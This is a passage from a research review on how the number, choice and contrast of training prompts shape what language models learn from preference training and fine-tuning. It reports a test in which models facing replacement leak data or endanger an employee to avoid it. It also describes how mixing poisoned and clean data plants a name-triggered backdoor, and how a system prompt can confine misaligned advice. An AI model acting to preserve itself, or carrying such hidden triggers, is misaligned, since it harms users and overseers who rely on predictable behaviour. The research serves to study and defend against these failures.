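Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, approach the budget question through theory. They bound the gap between the objective that developers compute from a finite sample and its true value over all prompts. With $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses to each, the part of the bound due to sampling is proportional to

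$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

Extra responses shrink only the second term. If the total $nK$ is fixed at $B$, the sum equals $(\sqrt{K}+1)/\sqrt{B}$, which is smallest when $K=1$. With four responses per prompt, the sum is 50% larger than with one. If a new prompt takes more resources to process than another response to an old one, the best $K$ is the ratio of the two amounts raised to the power 2/3. For example, four responses per prompt are best when a prompt takes eight times the resources of a response.

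This doesn't contradict the experiments, because measuring an average and learning from comparisons are different tasks. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, so it would learn nothing with only one response per prompt.

Another part of the analysis says more about coverage. A reward model learns from prompts in one mix and then scores responses to prompts in another. Tang and colleagues bound its average error in use by its root-mean-square error on the training distribution, multiplied by two factors. One factor measures how far the language model's responses have moved from those in the training data. The other depends only on the prompts. If prompts fall into kinds $s$, and differ between training and use only in how common each kind is, it equals

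$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(s)}}$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the share of each kind in use and $\rho_{\text{label}}(s)$ its share among the labeled prompts. Suppose half of an assistant's work is feedback on essays and half is coding:

| Labeled prompts | $C_{\text{prompt}}$ |
|---|---|
| 50% essays, 50% coding | 1 |
| 90% essays, 10% coding | 1.7 |
| 99% essays, 1% coding | 5.0 |
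| 100% essays | Infinite |

Ten times as many prompts in the same mix would not change the factor. They could reduce the error that the factor multiplies, but no number of essay prompts guarantees anything about coding. The bound describes the worst case, in which nothing learned about essays carries over to coding. According to the contrast account, this is rare for a pretrained model.

### Choosing prompts instead of adding them

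If many prompts are redundant, a developer should be able to discard them with little loss. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, sorted the prompts of two preference datasets into clusters by meaning and kept only the tenth of each cluster closest to its center. They then trained two Llama models with DPO on the original pairs for those prompts. In a further run, they kept the same tenth but added new response pairs, bringing the number of pairs to between half and slightly more than all of the original total. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval:

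| Model and dataset | All prompts | Representative tenth | The same tenth with extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SafeRLHF | 36.8% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Anthropic helpfulness | 18.1% | 20.1% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, SafeRLHF | 48.1% | 46.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, Anthropic helpfulness | 21.5% | 22.9% | 24.7% |

Training on a tenth of the prompts worked better than training on all of them in three of the four cases. But taking a tenth of every cluster keeps most of the topics, so the result shows that the number of prompts matters little when coverage stays about the same, and leaves open how much coverage matters.

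With the helpfulness data, cutting the prompts to a tenth also lowered scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that includes writing, science and coding. The two models' scores fell from 4.71 to 4.11 and from 5.79 to 5.14 on a ten-point scale, and extra pairs recovered only part of the loss. With SafeRLHF, one score rose and the other barely changed. Wang and colleagues wrote the extra pairs with a model they had fine-tuned and scored them with GPT-4, so here too the added responses may have changed the quality of the contrast as well as the number of comparisons.

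A different way of choosing looks for prompts that produce a contrast at all. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and compute the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$ for every pair. The preference variance of the prompt is the average of

$$\left(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

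The variance is 0 when all the responses tie and reaches 0.25 when the reward model is certain about every pair. For two responses with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, like those to the student's essay in the first example, $p$ is 0.82 and the variance is about 0.10. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the responses hardly differ. A request for help with hacking has high variance because the model may refuse or comply.

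Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. It also beat prompts chosen for the largest score gap between two responses, by 1 to 2 points in uncorrected win rate.

Their most striking result came from using UltraFeedback's original labels. Training Llama on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, while training on the full set never got above 36.5%. However, they did not test a random tenth for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a tenth chosen for being typical also often beat the full set, so some of the success may be because DPO needs little data on this benchmark, however the data is chosen.

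Their theoretical argument is less secure. They state that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, measured with the model's own implicit reward. This can't be right at the first step of ordinary DPO, when every implied preference is one half, so the variance is zero but the gradient is not. A weaker version of the idea is sound, because when two responses are nearly tied, their labels are nearly random, and the updates from many such pairs largely cancel.

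Like GRPO, selecting by variance also skips prompts that the model always answers badly, even though the model most needs a better example there. To teach a missing behavior, a developer would need to add a response from another source before measuring the contrast.

### A thousand examples of one preference

Most of these experiments test general chat quality, where a narrow dataset may do well enough. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, instead tested whether training on one type of preference carries over to others. They used four opposed pairs:

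- taking or avoiding risks,
- competing or collaborating,
- seeking immediate or delayed rewards,
- deciding by intuition or analysis.

Each training example describes a dilemma, states which side the user prefers, and gives the choice that fits. Preference-paired fine-tuning uses each dilemma twice, once with each side and its matching choice, and adds the two ordinary SFT losses. It has no rejected response, so it relies on a situation contrast, in which the stated preference and the right answer both change between the two prompts.

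The contrast mattered within a single type. Ordinary SFT on only one side of the pairs raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on that side from 48.3% to 85.3%, but lowered its accuracy from 63.5% to 35.3% when the prompt asked for the opposite side. The model had partly learned to make one kind of choice whatever the user wanted. With paired training, it reached 88.3% on the first side and 81.8% on the opposite side. One-sided training did not harm Llama-3.1-8B in this way on the same dilemmas, but on a second dataset it lowered the model's accuracy on the opposite side from 58.0% to 32.0%.

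When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples of one type, such as risk, it did best on that type and did not generalize well to the other three, even though accuracy on the trained type had leveled off at about 1,000 examples. Training on all four types together gave more even results, with slightly lower accuracy on each, and more mixed data raised the overall accuracy further. The mixed run appears to have used 1,000 examples of each type, so it also had more data in total. The extra data can't explain why the single-type runs generalized poorly, since their accuracy had already leveled off.

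This supports the coverage account, with two reservations. The prompt tells the model which preference to follow, so the experiment measures whether the model follows a stated preference, not whether it holds a value without being told. The four types are also quite different, and learning to give cautious advice is no particular reason to give collaborative advice. A lesson might transfer more easily between honesty about essays and honesty about failed tests, which are much more alike.

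The models transferred what they learned to a new format more readily than to a new preference. They trained only on multiple-choice questions, but they also got better at writing free-form advice that matched the stated preference. For Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-4o's rating of this advice rose from 6.5 to 7.5 out of 10 on one side and from 8.4 to 8.6 on the other.

### A small set for a whole assistant

The 2023 paper LIMA is the best-known case for training on very few prompts. It used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference pairs. Human judges then compared the trained model's responses to 300 new prompts with GPT-4's, and rated them as good or better in 43% of cases. LLaMA and GPT-4 are long out of date, but the experiment started from a base model, so earlier alignment training can't explain the result.

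The researchers examined 50 of the new test prompts and found that 43 had a training example in a related format, such as a question and answer or a letter. The model met the prompt's requirements in 88% of these 50 cases, compared with 80% on a set of 20 prompts without a related example. The drop for unfamiliar formats was modest, but the sample was tiny and all the prompts were still chat requests.

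A smaller part of the evaluation tested safety, which is closer to values. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with clearly malicious intent. The few safety examples had taught it something about refusing, but not enough to make it refuse reliably.

LIMA also found that training on varied questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, produced better responses than training on the same number of how-to articles from wikiHow. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve responses further. The paper is often cited to show that little data is enough, but in its experiments the variety of the data also mattered.

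The paper's claim that alignment mainly teaches a style is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics have objected that its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the hypothesis more precisely using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. It finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information.

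A kilobyte can hold a short paragraph, so a few examples could plausibly contain the whole lesson, but a developer still wouldn't know which examples those are. Short descriptions of honesty in general and of honesty about essays may be about the same length, and a small dataset can fit both.

### One mathematics problem

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The model wrote many solutions to it, and a program rewarded those with the right answer. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

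The prompt never changed, so everything the model learned from the reward came from contrasts among its own responses. The test covered other branches of mathematics, but its problems were similar to the training problem in format and in how solutions are checked. The model had also already seen a great deal of mathematics.

The team estimated that correcting the format of the answers accounted for all but 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained. In another run, they only encouraged the model to vary its output, with no reward for correct solutions, and accuracy still rose by 27.4 points. Because that training gave the model no information about which answers were right, it can't have taught the model mathematics and must have made existing abilities easier to use.

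This is strong evidence that one prompt can bring out a skill, but weaker evidence about values, because the math problems in the test all share one standard of success. Honesty and kindness call for different actions in different settings, and a model may be able to act honestly or kindly without consistently doing so.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Work on repairing damaged safety training comes closer to values. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, began with chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful examples so that they mostly stopped refusing. They then trained each model on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The test was a set of 330 other harmful requests. The table shows how often each model complied:

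| Model | Originally | After the damage | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models received the same example, but their results differed. Each ended a little below its own original rate, and Mistral remained the least safe. If the example itself had taught the models when to refuse, there would be little reason for them to end up in the same order as before. The example seems instead to have reactivated what each model had learned earlier from far more than one prompt.

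The choice of example also mattered. On a damaged Llama 2 model that complied with 95.2% of requests, training on general refusals cut the compliance rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about personalized financial advice left it at 15.2%. All of them carried over widely to other topics, but the broadest request worked best. Zhang and colleagues had picked their main example from 256 candidates by comparing the repaired model with the original on harmful prompts, so they needed many prompts to find the one they trained on.

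They explain the result using the gradients, the parameter changes that training on each example would make. For a single refusal, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The main directions also overlapped heavily with those of the average gradient over all the candidates. Different refusals therefore push a model in much the same way, as the contrast account would predict, although the method is SFT and uses no pairs.

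Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a similar pattern after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which can also weaken refusals. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful responses back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

They could also restore part of the behavior without any training, by starting each response with a phrase like "I'm sorry". This lowered the rate of harmful responses from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model given 256 examples of extra safety training before the damage, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one given about 10,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents which requests are harmful, and that fine-tuning only stopped this recognition from leading to refusal.

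Text that starts with an apology usually continues with a refusal whatever the request was, so the fixed opening is not clear proof of recognition. The difference between the two models is more informative. The same opening worked much better in the model with more prior safety training, so it must have relied on something learned in that training.

Both studies tested models with harmful chat requests, often on different topics from the repair examples but in the same role and format. Neither result shows that training on one refusal would stop an agent from taking a harmful action with its tools.

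### Two explanations and a test between them

A small number of prompts may be enough because they elicit a disposition the model already has. The results from the single mathematics problem and the repaired refusals both fit this explanation well. But much of the disposition to refuse came from earlier safety training, not pretraining, so a developer starting from a base model couldn't expect one example to produce the same result.

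Alternatively, a few prompts may appear to be enough because the tests resemble them. Song and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from one dataset, and most of LIMA's test prompts resembled examples in its training data. The clearest evidence for this reading comes from the study of opposed preferences, where accuracy on familiar prompts had leveled off while other types remained poorly learned. But resemblance does not easily explain why a small set of ethical advice improved behavior in tool-based scenarios.

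An experiment could separate the two readings by comparing a value common in human writing with one that the researchers invent. The familiar value might be admitting unwelcome facts, and the invented one might be declining to rank people born in the same month. The researchers would give a base model only enough SFT to answer questions, then train copies of it on preference pairs for one value or the other. They would use either ten prompts or 10,000, drawn from either one kind of situation or ten. The total number of pairs, the source of the responses and the size of the contrast would stay the same, so the runs with ten prompts would need many responses to each prompt.

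The tests would then move away from the training data in steps, from new prompts of the same kind to other topics, other roles and finally tasks with tools. After training on ten prompts from a single kind of situation, the two readings predict different results:

| Value and test | If the prompts elicit a disposition | If the tests merely resemble the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar value, similar situations | Appears | Appears |
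| Familiar value, distant situations | Appears | Fades |
| Invented value, similar situations | Weak without more prompts | Appears |
| Invented value, distant situations | Weak or absent | Fades |

The two middle rows are decisive. If ten prompts fail, the runs with more prompts and more kinds of situation would then show what a developer has to add. If 10,000 prompts of one kind don't help in distant situations but ten prompts of ten kinds do, the developer needs to cover more kinds of situation rather than add more prompts of the same kind.

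As a control for safety repair, researchers could take a model that has learned to answer questions but has never had safety training, and train it on the same single refusal. If it then refused harmful requests on many other topics, knowledge from pretraining would be enough to generalize from one example. If it refused only requests about security checks, the repaired models recovered because of the thousands of safety examples they had trained on earlier.

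## How contrasting examples change what a model generalizes

A preference pair compares two responses to one prompt, so by itself it can't show which feature of the prompt makes one response better than the other. Suppose a developer takes all its examples of candid feedback from one tutoring company's conversations, which all open with the company's system prompt. Every example then contains both a request for feedback and that system prompt, so a model could fit them all by being candid whenever a user wants feedback or by being candid only for this company.

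The earlier two-pair example had the same problem, but there honesty and length were features of the responses. Separating features of the prompt requires situation contrast, meaning similar prompts that call for different behavior. Recent SFT experiments show that such examples can determine whether a trained behavior appears at all.

### Number lists that teach German

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, started from subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that doesn't visibly contain it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then gave it 5,000 prompts from a user named Michael, each asking it to continue a list of numbers. They kept only the responses that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the model without the German instruction on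 these lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

The student never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The researchers named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy strengthens it. They call the teacher's lists poisoned, the ordinary lists clean, and the name Michael the trigger.

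| Training data for Qwen3-8B | German answers when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists | 33.6% |
| 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 general instructions | 0% |

Neither training longer on the poisoned lists nor using twenty times as many of them produced the effect. Adding general instructions didn't produce it either, so the added examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When general instructions replaced only half of the clean lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data therefore weakened the contrast but didn't remove it.

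The name was also necessary. When the team deleted the names from every example, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

In another series, they kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The student gave no German answers when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and its rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A repeat gave 36.7% at that share, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.

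Contrast isn't always necessary. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. With 15,000, it didn't learn the habit until the team added clean lists, after which its rate of German answers to Michael reached 98.7%. Clean examples also can't make up for too few poisoned ones. When the training data included 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to pick up the habit at about 500 poisoned lists and showed no sign of it at 400.

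### Old bird names and mislabeled digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual case because it depends on hidden patterns shared by two copies of one model. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with American bird names from an 1838 book. Each poisoned example began with "Michael:", asked for a bird species, and gave one of 208 obsolete names. The clean examples began with "James:" or "Alice:" and gave names from the book that are still in use. Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4.1 on the obsolete names can make it write like someone from the 19th century, even on unrelated subjects.

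When trained on 600 archaic names alone, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 current names raised that rate to 71.9%, but the rate stayed low for James and Alice. To test whether clean data and extra training steps alone could cause the increase, the team trained Gemma-3-4b-it on 100 archaic names and 20,500 current ones for the same number of steps. The persona rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% when 600 of the names were archaic.

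These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person who checked 220 of the answers it had marked as 19th-century found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Many of the rest had archaic fragments, but those also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between the names is real.

The closest contrast produced the highest persona rate. In training sets with 200 archaic bird names and 4,800 clean examples, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 60.1% when the clean answers were the modern names of the same birds, about 40% when they named other birds, and close to zero in runs that used general instructions instead. If "Black-capped Titmouse" goes with Michael and the modern name for the same bird goes with James, the age of the name is almost the only difference between the answers. Similarly, Huang and Goyal's DCRM measure is higher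 for preference pairs whose responses differ a lot in the desired way and little in other ways.

An experiment with a small image classifier shows most plainly which feature a model links to a label. Clarke and colleagues took a network that could read handwritten digits and trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7, along with 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then read 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 without the patch as 7, but only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch. It had mostly linked the label to the kind of digit rather than to the patch.

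After 9,000 ordinary, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 were added, the network stopped misreading unpatched digits and now read 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 were added instead, it read 6.2% of those patched digits as 7. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the difference.

The effect extends to harmful behavior. After training on examples of gaming a scoring rule under a system prompt that asked for such gaming, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time. When four fifths of the training set consisted of clean examples instead, the rate was 15.7%.

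### Why examples without the trigger move the credit to it

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Their version has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). If a full-strength trait counts as 1, fitting the data means choosing $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ to minimize

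$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 \;+\; q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 \;+\; a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 \;+\; c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

- $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ are the shares of the trait that the fit credits to the task and to the trigger.
- $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, which contain both features and the full trait.
- $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, which contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait.
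- $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.
- $a$ and $c$ are the penalties for crediting the task and the trigger.

The penalty for crediting a feature shrinks with the square of its strength, because a strong feature needs only a small coefficient to have a given effect. A request for numbers and a list as the answer together take up far more of an example than one name does. Clarke and colleagues therefore assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

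Setting the two derivatives to zero shows how the fit divides the credit, and then how much the trigger receives:

$$\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{b_{\text{task}}}=\frac{a+q\,n_c}{c}, \qquad b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Suppose the task feature is five times as strong as the trigger, so that $a=1$ and $c=25$, and there are 100 poisoned examples. With clean examples that match the task exactly ($q=1$), the credit shifts as follows:

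| Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Without clean examples, attributing the trait to the task fits the data with a smaller penalty, so the model attributes nearly all of it to the task. The trait then hardly appears when Michael asks an ordinary question, which contains his name but not the task. Each clean example contains the task without the trait, so it adds an error of $b_{\text{task}}^2$. With 250 clean examples, the penalty is 251 units for the task and 25 for the trigger, Michael's name, so the model attributes ten times as much of the trait to the trigger. The clean examples don't mention Michael, and they strengthen the trigger only by making the task a worse explanation for the trait.

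The formula also reproduces other parts of the evidence. Adding unrelated data, which has $q=0$, leaves the first row of the table unchanged. With only two poisoned examples, the trigger's credit cannot exceed 0.07, however many clean examples there are. For a training set of fixed size, the credit is highest when the set mixes poisoned and clean examples, and near zero when it contains only one kind.

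The formula doesn't reproduce every result. In the formula, poisoned examples alone can never move much credit to the trigger, yet 50,000 of them were enough to do so in Gemma-3-4b-it. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, but the German habit never appeared in Gemma-3-4b-it when plain gradient descent replaced the usual optimizer, AdamW. Finally, the formula penalizes large changes, while the German and bird-name runs had no explicit penalty, so the penalty must represent a looser tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model.

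Measurements inside the network give the explanation some independent support. The team found that the German instruction shifts Qwen3-8B's internal activity by about 736 units in a particular direction. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists moved 100 units in that direction on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from other people, too little to change its answers. A student trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean lists moved 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for anyone else. The poisoned lists alone thus taught a slight tendency toward German for everyone, and the contrast with clean lists made that tendency strong and specific to Michael.

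### One set of examples, two values

Clean examples can settle what a model learns from ambiguous data, and so can changing what the model learns beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. Anthropic has used a related method, training Claude on documents about its constitution.

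Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with those preferences might value affordability, value American things, or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another by attachment to America. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese transcripts.

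The tests for the affordability value measured how often the model preferred the more affordable item in subjects the transcripts never mentioned, such as art, transportation and fashion. The tests for the American value elicited political opinions on economic and cultural matters. Across four training runs, each copy generalized toward the value in its own documents. Copies trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed the values less strongly.

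A developer could also have separated the two values by adding examples of a choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap imported one. The documents separated them without those examples. In terms of the regression, the documents would make one of the two explanations easier to credit.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools, with the assistant's reasoning written out. These are the shares of harmful actions:

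| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. At the largest amounts of data, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on written-out reasoning caught up, and both versions were close to zero.

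The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules. Models trained on only the rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations cut the rate of such reasoning from 20% to 2%, apparently because they leave fewer ways to misread a rule. Splitting the rules cut it to 12%.

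These results complicate the idea that models learn values from contrasts. If a preference for cream cheese can lead to two different values, the examples alone aren't enough to predict what a model will learn. That also depends on which explanation is easiest for the model to learn, given its previous training.

### When a few examples outweigh the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got weaker results. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model took from the cheese data, or simply changed its opinions directly. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows a value, the sum

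$$T(\text{documents and cheese})-T(\text{cheese})-T(\text{documents})+T(\text{neither})$$

is positive only when the two together do more than their separate effects added up. Of twelve results, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Three of the models favored America more strongly without the cheese data than with it. Much of the effect in those models therefore came from the documents alone. The replication had only one training run per setting and had to reconstruct some of the original data, so it doesn't refute the finding, but the effect is clearly small and unreliable.

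Their own experiment shows the same idea more clearly, because it uses an invented world that no model has read about in pretraining. The model assigns trading voyages to crews. It can follow a charter, which sets qualifications and then gives priority to crews with fewer recent voyages, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The team trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one rule or the other. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the charter and the price always favored the same crew.

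On new assignments where the two rules disagreed, the copy with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy with the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with cases in which the rules disagreed and the dispatcher followed the rule that each copy's documents had not taught. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the second.

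The imbalance is not so surprising, because an assignment on which both rules agree gives no evidence about which one to follow, just as a feature shared by two responses cancels out of a preference pair. The 164 conflicting cases were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished the rules, and they all favored the same one. A developer who only counted examples would have missed their influence and judged the dataset 98% harmless.

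Questions in chat didn't reveal the change. The copy that now usually chose the cheapest crew still described the charter accurately and claimed to prefer following rules over profit, about as often as the copy that followed the charter. If values are defined by behavior, the two copies had different values even though they said similar things about their values.

The safety result held up better, at least in one model. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, adding the documents to fine-tuning cut harmful actions from 48% to 3% in Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 14% to 11% in Qwen3-32B. In their own runs with Qwen2.5-32B, making 2% of the fine-tuning examples oppose the specification raised the share of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with the documents. With the same 2% but no documents, the share was 65%. At 20% opposing examples, the share with the documents reached 67%, about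 the model's starting level, though fine-tuning alone still did worse.

Other kinds of training also weakened the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues replaced SFT on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning in a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first. The charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that the effects of its documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

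### Teaching where a value applies, or confining it by accident

Situation contrast can be dangerous when training a value, but it is useful for teaching the value's limits. A model that has learned to correct false claims should still write a false line for a liar in a play. For example, a reward model might have one weight for honesty and another for honesty in fiction, which applies only when the prompt asks for a story or a script.

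In the first pair, a user asks whether a false claim is true, and the honest response wins. The responses differ by $(1, 0)$, so this pair affects only the general weight. With weights of $(1, 0)$, the reward model also gives the playwright's honest line a 73% chance of beating the lie, which is the wrong choice. In the second pair, the playwright's lie wins, and the difference is $(-1,-1)$. Weights of $(1,-2)$ give the preferred response a 73% chance in both situations. More factual questions could not have taught the model the second weight, because its feature is zero in all of them.

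In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, training a small model on both sides of each paired dilemma taught it to follow either preference, which training on only one side had not done.

The same contrast can limit a value that should be general. Suppose the tutoring company's candid examples go into a large training set whose other feedback conversations are mildly flattering. The requests are similar, but the company's system prompt distinguishes the candid examples from the flattering ones. By the logic of the regression, the model should learn to be candid under that system prompt and flattering elsewhere, even though the candid examples alone might have made it a little more candid everywhere.

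Clarke and colleagues observed this kind of confinement with a harmful trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and tested it on unrelated questions:

| Training data | Misaligned answers under the special system prompt | Misaligned answers otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice with ordinary system prompts | Not applicable | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| The same, plus 30,000 general instructions | Not applicable | 3.4% to 6.4% |
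| Risky advice under a special system prompt, plus 30,000 general instructions | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

Before training, 4.8% of the model's answers counted as misaligned, so the general instructions removed nearly all of the trait except where a distinctive prompt had marked the risky examples. That prompt told the model to be malicious, which could have encouraged bad answers by itself. But when the team used 6,000 risky examples marked with a meaningless tag instead, 38.7% to 43.5% of answers were misaligned with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

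Clarke and colleagues didn't test a desirable trait, and they used SFT instead of preference pairs. But the regression doesn't depend on whether the trait is good, and a preference pair can teach a model to favor candor only under a certain system prompt, just as it can teach honesty outside fiction. They suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardizing features that reveal where data came from, such as unique templates, before mixing datasets. A developer could also spread the candid examples over many system prompts and include the tutoring company's prompt in conversations unrelated to feedback.

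The 5,000 poisoned number lists looked harmless and were harmless when used alone. The backdoor depended on combining them with the ordinary lists, so checking each dataset separately would miss it.

### Measuring both sides of a boundary

To find out whether a model has learned when a preference applies, researchers have to test it both in situations where the preference applies and in situations where it doesn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of situations for assistants that remember what their users like. The remembered preference and the user's request are the same within each pair, but the circumstances differ so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations.

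In one example, a user who drinks only single-origin pour-over coffee asks what to order at a market where drinks are bought with wristband credit. In one version, the user has enough credit for the pour-over, so that is the right recommendation. In the other, the credit covers only the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose among four prepared replies, it picked the fitting one both times. When it wrote its own reply to the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop.

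The benchmark counts a pair as a success only if the model handles both situations correctly, so a model that always follows the preference scores zero even though it gets one situation in every pair right. The table shows results for five of the eight models. In the written test, Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a reply hedged by offering both options.

| Model | Chose fitting replies in both situations | Wrote fitting replies in both | Followed the preference in both written replies |
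|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

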